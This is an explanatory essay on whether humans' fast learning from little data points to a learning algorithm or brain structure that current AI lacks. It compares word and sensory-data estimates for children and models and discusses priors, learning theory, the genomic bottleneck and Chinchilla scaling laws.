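# Fast Human Learning, Efficient Learning Algorithms and the Thousand Brains Theory

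## The argument from how quickly people learn

People learn from much less data than current AI models do. AI models now match or beat people at many tasks, but developers train them with far more text, images and practice than anyone could take in during a lifetime. Some researchers infer that the brain has an efficient way of learning that AI lacks and that someone could discover. Others reply that the comparison is unfair, because people come to every new task with years of experience, an evolved brain and a very large number of neural connections.

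The usual examples are learning a first language and learning to drive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said 10 hours in a 2025 interview with him. Both driving figures are round numbers, not measurements, but the gap between people and machines would remain even if they were far off. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's first sixteen years as training.

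People can often learn from a single example too. Most people who are told once that an unfamiliar animal is an okapi will name the next okapi correctly. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) make the same point about handwriting in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Someone who has seen a new character once can recognise other people's versions of it, draw new examples of it and break it into its parts. By comparison, the standard collection of handwritten digits for training machines has about 6,000 images of each digit.

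### Networks, training and sample efficiency

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one (the error, L) and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that helps:

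new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates these rates, and gradient descent uses them to adjust the weights step by step. A language model learns this way by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text, where the right answer is whatever actually comes next.

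A learning algorithm is the rule by which a learner changes in response to data, such as gradient descent. An architecture is the fixed structure in which learning takes place, such as the wiring of a network. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task that favours some hypotheses over others, whether inborn, built in or learned earlier. For example, a new driver who already expects cars to be solid and pedestrians to have intentions has a much stronger prior than a network with random weights. Models get most of their prior from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they usually predict text or images from a huge dataset. Developers then train them for particular jobs.

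Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. That amount depends on how much earlier experience is counted. A learner driver has had either 20 hours of relevant data, or 20 hours plus sixteen years of seeing and moving about. Similarly, a pretrained model given a new task has had either a handful of examples, or a handful plus trillions of words. Much of the dispute is over which human total to compare with which model total.

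### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. People reach general competence on a limited amount of data.
2. People are physical systems, so a learner with their sample efficiency is physically possible.
3. Current AI models need far more data to reach comparable performance.
4. Earlier experience, richer data and the size of the brain do not account for the difference.
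5. People therefore have a learning algorithm or architecture that current AI lacks, and it explains their sample efficiency.
6. General intelligence requires structures like those of the brain, because nothing else could do the same work.

Step 2 is the existence claim, step 5 is the missing-ingredient claim, and step 6 is the brain-structure claim. These claims are often made together, but they need very different amounts of support.

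The existence claim needs only step 1 and is hard to deny. Sutskever told Patel that human learning is "a proof that it can be done", but cautioned that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy. A newborn also has an evolved brain, so human learning shows only that fast learning is possible from that starting point. An engineer who begins with random weights may also have to create an equivalent starting point.

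All of this can be true even if the missing-ingredient claim is false. Suppose brains learn from little data only because they have so many connections, and an ordinary network of the same size, given the same upbringing, would do as well. People would still prove that such learning is possible, but AI would lack only scale. The missing-ingredient claim can also be true while the brain-structure claim is false, if the missing algorithm would run well on a machine that looks nothing like a brain. The standard comparison is flight. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the Wright brothers succeeded when they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics, according to a remark in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that Lake and colleagues quote.

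The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. Anyone who accepts the missing-ingredient claim has to rule out several mundane explanations, or at least show that their effects are too small to explain how quickly people learn.

### Data, computation and energy

Sample efficiency concerns how much experience a learner needs, which is different from how much computation it uses. In the old video game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Lake and colleagues compared a professional player, who had about two hours of practice, with the Deep Q-Network, a game-playing system from 2015. The network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and still scored less than a tenth of the human level. Improved versions had nearly caught up with the professional by 2016, but they also needed hundreds of hours. As Lake and colleagues note, these hours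 measure experience in the game, not the time the computer spent on training. The network also replayed each stored frame about eight more times, which took extra computation but added no new experience.

A designer can often trade data efficiency against computing efficiency. A learner that replays its memories or practises in imagination gets more out of each real example but does more calculation. So a system might need no more experience than a child and still need a data centre to process it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases this guess on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and comparisons of how much data people and machines need do little to support it.

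Energy use is a separate issue because it depends on the hardware. The same training run on a more energy-efficient chip uses less electricity but the same amount of data, so a brain's low power consumption is weak evidence about its learning rule.

### Six possible explanations

Several things could make people fast learners. Each leads to different expectations about what experiments should find.

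| Explanation | What it would mean | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning rule | Brains change their connections in a way that extracts more from each example | A new rule closes much of the gap in an ordinary network, with data, size and starting point held equal |
| Better inborn structure | The brain's initial wiring already suits a world of objects, space and other minds | Newborns show an ability before they could have learned it, and networks with the same structure built in need much less data |
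| Inborn drives | Curiosity, social interest and other rewards steer learning towards what is useful | Adding such drives to an artificial learner sharply cuts the data it needs |
| Earlier experience | People have practised related skills for years before the task begins | People slow down badly when a task makes their experience useless, and well-pretrained networks learn new tasks as fast as people do |
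| Richer or self-chosen data | Children use many senses at once and decide what to look at and try | An ordinary network learns much faster from a child's stream of experience, or when it selects its own examples |
| Larger network | The brain has many more connections than current models | The need for data keeps falling as networks grow, quickly enough to reach the human level at brain size |

The missing-ingredient claim would be stronger if people learn quickly because of a better learning rule or better inborn structure, and weaker if the cause is earlier experience, richer data or sheer size. Inborn drives are harder to classify, because a designer would have to supply them but could add them to an ordinary learning algorithm. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives these drives much of the credit. According to Web Directions' summary of *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something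 fundamental about the brain*, he argues that evolution equipped people with complex loss functions (measures of error for learning to reduce) and a "steering subsystem" that guides what they learn.

The explanations can also work together. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that brains are hugely oversized networks that learn in very large steps (a high η) from small, varied and heavily filtered data. If he is right, no single row of the table explains fast human learning by itself.

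Evolution comes up in almost every version of this debate, usually as a reason to discount the human figures, on the grounds that people had their pretraining over millions of years. Patel answers that the genome is too small for this, at 3 gigabytes against terabytes for a leading model. The genome is in fact smaller than he says, since three billion letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. That is too small to store a network's worth of finished weights, but it leaves room for compact instructions about wiring and reward, and Patel himself thinks evolution probably supplied something of that sort. If so, evolution explains part of the gap through inborn structure and drives, which AI might still lack.

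In reply to the evolutionary explanation, Sutskever accepts that people may have strong inborn priors for vision and movement, because their ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, so he takes people's ability to learn them as a sign of better learning in general. This inference is weakened by the fact that a new skill can draw on old abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and that people designed mathematical notation and programming languages for human learners.

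If earlier experience fully explained how quickly people learn, pretrained models should also pick up new skills with little further training. Patel observes that developers instead employ hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is probably the best evidence in his essay, though it covers only skills that developers train into a model's weights. Pretrained models can also adapt to examples in their input without any change to their weights (in-context learning), and a few examples are often enough.

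### From Lake to Patel

Lake and colleagues made the best-known academic version of the argument. They held that neural networks of the time lacked several ingredients of human thought: an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models of how things work, the ability to build new concepts from old parts, and learning how to learn. One of their reviewers objected that people and the Frostbite network were not doing the same task, because the person had years of relevant experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, so researchers need to explain what form people's knowledge takes and how they use it so quickly. They took no firm position on how much of that knowledge is inborn.

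Lake and colleagues doubted that more training alone would make neural networks learn as quickly as people, and they had some evidence. After pretraining on the characters of five alphabets, the best neural networks were wrong 23 per cent of the time when recognising a new character from one example, compared with 4 per cent for people. A program with pen strokes, parts and relations built into it matched people after the same pretraining. The result favours built-in structure, but in a narrow field where the designers knew what to build in. Lake and colleagues did not hold the brain-structure claim either. They thought that neuroscience put few firm constraints on theories of intelligence, and preferred to understand the mind's "software" before its "hardware".

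Pretraining on an enormous scale has since given networks the rich starting point they lacked in 2016. The gap between networks and people remains, but its most striking measure is now the amount of data used in pretraining, rather than the hours a network needs to learn one game.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and co-founded Numenta, identified the missing ingredient from anatomy. In a review that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, Byrnes reports two of the reasons Hawkins gives in his book *A Thousand Brains* for thinking that one learning algorithm runs throughout the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The first is that its detailed circuits look remarkably alike everywhere. The second is that it expanded within a few million years, which is too short a time for evolution to invent many new abilities but long enough to make more copies of one thing. Neither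 reason bears directly on sample efficiency, since a single algorithm could run throughout the neocortex and still need a great deal of data.

Hawkins also comes closest to the brain-structure claim. Mind Matters' *Intelligence* discusses an *MIT Technology Review* interview with him titled "We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain". Taken literally, the title is a prediction about what researchers must do first. Engineers might need to study the brain to find the right principle and then build it into something quite unlike a brain.

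Byrnes shares the premise about the cortex and calls it an existence proof of a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the design must be fairly simple, because it fits in the genome, and very general, because people used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. His example is a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot and improves rapidly within hours, with no research project beforehand. Patel uses the same example, but his main evidence is the amount of data used to train current models, and he concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Some forecasts now depend on such a learner being within reach. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, for example, relies on future AI systems inventing a highly sample-efficient algorithm.

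Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* takes the opposing view. It argues that people who learn to drive in thirty hours are building on about two decades of pretraining. In an exchange with Knoche, Byrnes conceded that the simple driving comparison is not like for like. A fairer test would give a known learning algorithm the same experience as a person, eighteen years of varied life and then thirty hours at the wheel, and see whether it could drive. No one has shown that a known algorithm would pass this test.

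Knoche grants that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how different the missing ideas will be from existing methods. Knoche expects them to be similar. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a world model and plans with it, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, perhaps with a few conventional additions. This guess is untested, and by his estimate the network would need more than a thousand times the memory of a current Tesla's computer.

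## How much data people and AI models receive

Language is the easiest part of the comparison to check because researchers can count words on both sides. Patel estimates that a person receives 200 million words by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens receives about 50,000 times as much language as Patel's adult, and one trained on 100 trillion receives about 500,000 times as much. A million-fold gap would require about 200 trillion tokens, though Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold".

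### Counting words

Home recordings suggest that 2,000 words an hour is a high estimate for young children. The studies reviewed in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* found averages of 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, from recordings lasting ten minutes to twelve hours. All-day recordings better represent ordinary life. In one large set that Knoche cites, children under four wore a recorder, and software estimated how many words nearby adults spoke. The average was about 13,000 words in twelve hours, or 1,100 an hour. That is probably too low for childhood as a whole, because the software didn't count words from other children or television, and toddlers don't read yet.

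The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank gives a high and a low estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). In the high estimate, a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, which almost exactly matches Patel's hourly rate. Reading two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years would bring the total to about 400 million words by age 20. In the low estimate, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, reads little, and reaches only about 30 million by age 20.

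Many AI companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but some developers of open models publish it. Knoche lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The table divides the lowest and highest of these figures by the human totals.

| Human estimate | Words | Ratio for 15 trillion tokens | Ratio for 40 trillion tokens |
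|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, little talk or reading, age 20 | 30 million | 500,000 | 1.3 million |
| Patel, adulthood | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Frank, talkative home and heavy reading, age 20 | 400 million | 37,500 | 100,000 |

A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the ratios are about a quarter smaller when counted in words. No plausible correction to the human figures would bring them close to the models' figures.

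Differences in how much language people hear may be more informative than the ratios between people and AI models. Frank points out that a child who has heard a tenth as much language as other children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. If flexible reasoning came from the quantity of language alone, a tenfold shortage should impair it much more.

The ratios show how much text developers used, not how little would have been enough, so they measure sample efficiency only indirectly. Training sets have grown about eightyfold since GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on 500 billion tokens, and the gap between people and models has grown with them. Models trained on 40 trillion tokens have also learned more facts and languages than any person. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent "autocomplete", which suggests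 that the gap is real even if the totals exaggerate it. The BabyLM challenge tests sample efficiency more directly by limiting entrants to 10 or 100 million words of training text.

### Adding the senses

Children also see, hear, touch and move around, and a model that trains only on text does none of these things. Yann LeCun, who founded a company called AMI Labs after 12 years as a leader of AI research at Meta, argues that this reverses the comparison. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years:

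2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A byte is eight bits, and a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. LeCun compared a four-year-old with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. He concluded that the child has seen 50 times more data. On these assumptions, a child has seen as much data as the model after 300 hours awake.

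The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second for each fibre. In *How much the eye tells the brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed moving natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and used an array of electrodes to record seven types of ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The cells averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on type, so LeCun's figure was about eight times too high. From these results, the researchers estimated that a human retina sends data at about the speed of an Ethernet connection (Kram, 2006, *Penn Researchers Calculate How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*).

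Knoche reworks the estimate with these measurements. He takes a million fibres per eye at 10 bits a second each, and multiplies by 1.2 rather than 2 to include the second eye, because both eyes see mostly the same thing. That gives 12 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so the total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. For text, he takes 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits each, an estimate of the information left once predictable spelling and wording are removed. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model. Counting each token at the 16 bits it takes up on a disk lowers the ratio to about 4.

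LeCun (2025) revised his earlier figures, lowering the rate to one byte a second for each fibre, close to the guinea pig result, and assuming a larger training set of 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. The child's total is now 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model's is 0.9 × 10¹⁴, so the fiftyfold gap has almost disappeared. He used the same numbers in *World Models* (2026). The slides still end with the line that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. On stage in Paris, he said that the two amounts are about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

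A lack of visual data does not seem to be the main obstacle, because developers have plenty of video. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour, which is about as long as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2, one of the systems in his slides, trained on a million hours, about sixty times as much. Yet he says in the same slides that current robots are nowhere near as intelligent as a cat. Internet video differs from a child's view of the world in kind rather than amount, because a child chooses where to look and sees the results of its own actions. LeCun does not think more data is enough, and wants a new architecture that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel.

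Byrnes also objects that leading models now train on images as well as text, so a comparison that counts what a child sees should count those images too. He does not know how much data they would add, but guesses that it is a lot.

### Why the totals disagree

Patel also adds up the input from all the senses, but he counts it in tokens and reaches the opposite conclusion from LeCun. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood. A total of 100 billion would be 400 times smaller than a 40-trillion-token training set, whereas Knoche's estimate for sight alone, up to the age of 12, is 15 times larger.

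Much of the disagreement comes from the units. The amount of information in a token varies. The designers of a model that takes in images choose how many patches to cut each picture into and how many frames of a video to keep, and a patch can count as one token however much detail it holds. Patel does not show his working, but his 100 billion tokens, spread over eighteen years of waking life, come to about 260 a second. Knoche's 12 million bits a second would be 3 million tokens a second if each token carried only 4 bits, as he assumes for text.

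Counting in bits avoids this problem but creates another, because the number depends on where in the nervous system the bits are counted. According to *The restless brain*, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it and 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. Conscious awareness receives 100 or fewer. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye put out about 1.6 billion bits a second, while human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at only about 10.

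The next table multiplies each rate by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares the result with Knoche's figure for 40 trillion tokens of text.

| Where the count takes place | Bits a second | Total by age 12, compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 12,500 times as much |
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
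| Optic nerves (Knoche, from the guinea pig data) | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | one-eightieth |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | one eighty-thousandth |

The same child can therefore have a large surplus or a large deficit of data, depending on the row chosen. The top rows overstate the child's data relative to the model's because they compare raw light with finished text, and a person who writes about a scene has already discarded nearly everything the eye took in. The bottom row understates the child's data. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits a second covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, which for a typist includes which key is pressed but not how hard. A child can learn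 from much that never affects what it does at that moment. The optic nerve is probably the fairest place to count, since everything the brain learns through sight has to pass through it.

Even there, much of the data is repetitive. A child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, and Knoche's total does not allow for that. LeCun answers that repetition is useful. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) summarises his view that self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts missing parts of its input, works well only on redundant data. This makes sense because a learner can predict only what follows a pattern. Television static contains a huge number of bits because no dot helps to predict the next, but for the same reason it contains nothing to learn. When a bottle falls, a child can learn that it will drop and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will land. The droplets add many bits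 to the count and the regular fall adds very few, so the count is a poor guide to how much a child could have learned.

### People who are blind, deaf or deafblind

Patel and Byrnes both argue that people who receive much less sensory data do not learn much less. If they are right, the volume of sensory data does not explain how well people learn. Byrnes recalls that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he did not check the figure. He says people born blind are still about as capable as everyone else except where sight directly matters, and he says the same of deafblind people. Neither he nor Patel cites any studies.

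The strength of this argument depends partly on the 99 per cent figure. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together double the total. If so, a blind child would still get about half of the doubled total, which is far more information than the text contains. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun points to touch as the source of data for blind children.

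Children born blind learn to talk, go to school and enter demanding professions. Many reach for objects, crawl and walk later than sighted children, probably because sight gives babies a reason to move towards things. Vision therefore seems to speed up some early learning without being necessary for general intelligence. However, averages for blind children are hard to interpret because premature birth and several other causes of blindness can also affect the brain. Blind children also learn from people who can see. When a parent tells a blind child that the neighbour's dog is behind the fence, the child gets the useful part of a visual scene in a few words.

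Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. He doesn't estimate how much signed language they take in, though it is as much a language as speech. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently are exposed to a full language from birth, and they reach the main milestones at about the same ages as hearing children. Their total may well be lower because they miss overheard speech, but Patel's argument depends on how much lower it is.

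Most deaf children, though, have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born. Unless hearing aids or implants give these children clear access to speech, they may receive very little language in their first years. People who learn their first language late often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even after decades of daily signing. They also tend to take longer to understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Deaf children of fluent signers mostly have neither problem. Both groups are deaf, so the difference is probably due to early access to language, along with the family conversation and schooling that depend on it.

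How well children learn from little data seems to depend more on what they receive, and when, than on how many bits reach the brain. Hearing very little does little harm to a child with fluent signers at home, but going without language in the early years can do lasting harm.

Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. Her teacher began spelling words into her hand when she was six, and she later earned a university degree. Her life shows that a person can learn enough language through touch to become highly educated, but she had been able to see and hear for her first nineteen months. Complete loss of both senses from birth is rare. Most people classed as deafblind have some sight or hearing left, and some of the conditions that cause deafblindness also cause intellectual disability. Outcomes vary widely, so Byrnes's general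 claim about deafblind people goes beyond the evidence.

Blindness is the strongest of these cases against LeCun's argument, because blind people learn without vision, the only source of data in his total. But it does not show that text alone is enough, since blind and deaf children still handle objects, feel the results of their own movements and live among people who respond to them.

### What each word is worth

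Frank gives three possible reasons why children need so little language: evolution may have prepared the brain for the world it will meet, the senses connect words to things, and other people shape what a child hears. The total amount of data received doesn't account for the first reason, because it leaves out the assumptions each learner starts with.

The third reason is the quality of the input. Adults often talk to toddlers in short sentences about something both of them can see, and they answer when the child speaks, while a model trained on web pages has no such shared setting and gets no replies. Frank sees some support for this in how much better language models became at conversation after developers trained them on human feedback. That is fairly weak evidence, since the models had already learned the language from hundreds of billions of words before they got the feedback.

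Frank also suspects that some of the gap comes from differences in testing. Developers give models hard written problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help. But adults have received far less language than models and can still pass most of the tests that models take, so he expects a gap to remain even under fairer tests.

Even Frank's heavy reader has met only one word for every 100,000 tokens in the largest published training set. If better input explained the whole difference, conversation would have to be 100,000 times as instructive as the web, which is hard to believe. A smaller advantage is more plausible, particularly if inborn knowledge and the senses explain part of the difference and models could manage with less text than developers give them.

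## What learning theory and scaling laws imply

Learning theory shows how much a learner's starting assumptions can matter. Scaling laws offer a rough test of another explanation, that people need less data because the brain is larger than any current model.

### No learner is good at every problem

The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem. Suppose an island has 2m kinds of animal, and an unknown rule makes each kind either dangerous or safe. A learner is told about at most m of them and must then judge one picked at random from the whole island. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves the theorem in roughly these steps:

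1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether each kind is dangerous.
2. The learner knows about at most half of the kinds, so at least half the time it has to judge one it has never met.
3. The coin toss for an unfamiliar kind has nothing to do with the others, so the learner is wrong half the time, however it reasons.
4. Averaged over all the ways the coins could fall, its error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
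5. At least one particular way must give an error of 1/4 or more, and there the algorithm fails.

Another algorithm might do well in that case but would fail in a different one. Sutherland also reports David Wolpert's result that, averaged over all possible worlds, every algorithm is equally good at predicting cases it has not seen.

The real world has regularities. Animals that look alike tend to behave alike, for example, and a learner that expects this will beat one that doesn't. The speed at which people learn therefore implies that they have a prior suited to the world. But an ordinary neural network also does far better than chance on new examples, so its architecture and learning rule must give it a useful prior too. The theorem doesn't show which prior is better, or how much of the human prior is inborn. It does imply that some of the human prior doesn't come from experience, because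 a baby needs a prior to learn anything from its first experiences.

According to Sutherland, a much stronger conclusion was drawn from a related theorem by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. They argued in 2024 that learning to behave like a human is computationally intractable, so human-like AI is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. Sutherland replies that their proof shows only that every reasonably fast algorithm fails on some problems. Human behaviour need not be one of those problems, and people do manage to learn it.

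### What a good prior is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a prior in exact numbers. Suppose someone presses an unfamiliar button and a lamp comes on. Either the button always turns on the lamp, or the lamp flickers at random and is on half the time. Light after a press is certain in the first case and has a probability of one half in the second, so each success doubles the odds that the button works. After n successes in a row:

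odds that the button works = prior odds × 2ⁿ

| Prior odds that the button works | Presses needed to be 95 per cent sure |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 in favour | 1 |
| Even | 5 |
| 1,000 to 1 against | 15 |

All three people see the same evidence and update in the same way. An observer who didn't know their starting beliefs might think the first person had a much better learning algorithm.

When there are many possibilities, a prior can save far more than 14 presses, which is a small saving next to the 100,000-fold gap between people and language models. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features, such as stripes or horns, describe each kind of animal on the island. There are then 2²⁰ possible kinds, or about a million. If a learner considers every pattern of danger equally likely, the kinds it has met tell it nothing about the others, as with the coin tosses, so it has to meet nearly all of them. Another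 learner assumes that a single feature makes an animal dangerous but doesn't know which one. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong features, and after nine examples the chance that any are left is below 4 per cent.

The second learner needs nine examples instead of a million only because it starts with a prior that can be stated in one sentence. That prior would make it fail badly if danger depended on a combination of features. Experiments, including ones that remove familiar cues from a video game, can test how much people rely on priors of this kind.

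### An ideal learner that nobody can run

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose prior covers every pattern a computer program could produce. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with all programs and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so a program one bit longer gets half the weight. As data arrive, the learner discards the programs that predicted them wrongly. In the simplest version, it predicts whatever the programs with most of the remaining weight predict.

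This learner needs very little data. The weights start with a total of at most 1, and each mistake removes at least half of the remaining total. The program that produces the data never makes a mistake, so it keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The learner can therefore make at most L mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a trillion predictions.

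Solomonoff induction doesn't violate the no-free-lunch theorem, because a long series of coin tosses has no short program that generates it, and the learner can only guess. For similar reasons, some knowledge takes a lot of data to learn with any algorithm. Nobody can work out the capital of Mongolia from the capitals of other countries. Language models learn a huge number of such facts, and even with a better learning rule, the facts would still have to be in the training data.

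No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to run every program, and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. Sutherland mentions other universal learners from a 2021 paper by Preetum Nakkiran. They match any algorithm up to a constant factor, but the constants are too large for practical use.

A highly sample-efficient algorithm must exist in the mathematical sense, regardless of how humans learn. Human learning adds evidence that such learning is possible with a realistic amount of computation. Sample efficiency alone does not support the claim that general intelligence requires brain-like structures, since Solomonoff's learner has no neurons or layers. Defenders of that claim would have to show that only something brain-like can learn from little data with a feasible amount of computation, and no known theorem shows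 this.

### How much of a prior fits in a genome

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse leads to would fill 450 terabytes, or 600,000 genomes. Less than 750 megabytes is available to describe the brain, because much of the genome has little to do with it.

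The genome is far too small to store a finished brain, as Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. But a short description can still be a powerful prior, as the learner that needed only nine examples shows. Genes can specify rules, such as which cell types connect to each other, and development can apply the same rule millions of times.

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that inborn wiring of this kind explains most animal behaviour. He attributes animals' fast learning to the highly structured brains they are born with, rather than to especially clever learning algorithms. The wiring is too complex for the genome to specify in full, so the genome must encode it in compressed form. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that a similar one could lead to artificial networks that learn rapidly.

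*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later study, turns the idea into a training method with two nested loops, an inner one representing an animal's learning and an outer one representing evolution. Only a small amount of information can pass from the outer loop to the inner one, so the method must compress the network's weights, losing some detail. In the study's results, this pushed the networks towards simple, reusable circuits that could adapt to changes in the environment. A genome with limited capacity might therefore help learning, because it has no room for solutions that work only in a narrow setting.

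The argument is most convincing for animals such as foals, which stand within hours of birth. People are helpless for much longer and learn far more of what they eventually do. If inborn structure does explain their speed, finding an equivalent for AI could take a great deal of data. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow, sample-inefficient outer process that trains a fast, sample-efficient inner one. An engineer who copied both processes would need enough data for the slow one as well as the fast one.

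Adam Marblestone told Patel in December 2025 that the brain owes its success more to its inborn reward functions than to its architecture. A reward function determines which outcomes a learner seeks, and it can be very short. A duckling, for instance, is born with a tendency to follow the first large moving thing it sees. This tendency takes up little of the genome, and the duckling learns from experience what its mother looks like.

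Inborn rewards can affect what a learner discovers. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including some in which earlier systems had hardly scored. But it needed vastly more play than a person, so the extra reward alone did not make it sample-efficient. Marblestone has a much richer set of drives in mind, but nobody has built such a set and measured how much data it saves.

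### Whether a larger network would be enough

Larger language models need less data to reach the same error, so some of the human advantage might come from having 100 trillion synapses. The usual way to estimate how much is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula now called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

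L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra error due to the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error due to limited training data. The experiments determine A, B, E, a and b.

Patel uses this law to argue that size can't explain the gap. He says even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short.

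Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger network only by using less data. At the best split, called compute-optimal, making the network 1 per cent larger lowers the error by as much as using 1 per cent less data raises it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the calculus, which gives:

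a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. In an infinitely large network the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to equal the old total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough:

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The result is small because limited data already causes about half of the avoidable error in a compute-optimal model. Removing the other half only lets the data term double before the total error returns to its original level. If b is one third, the term doubles when the amount of data falls by a factor of 2³, or 8.

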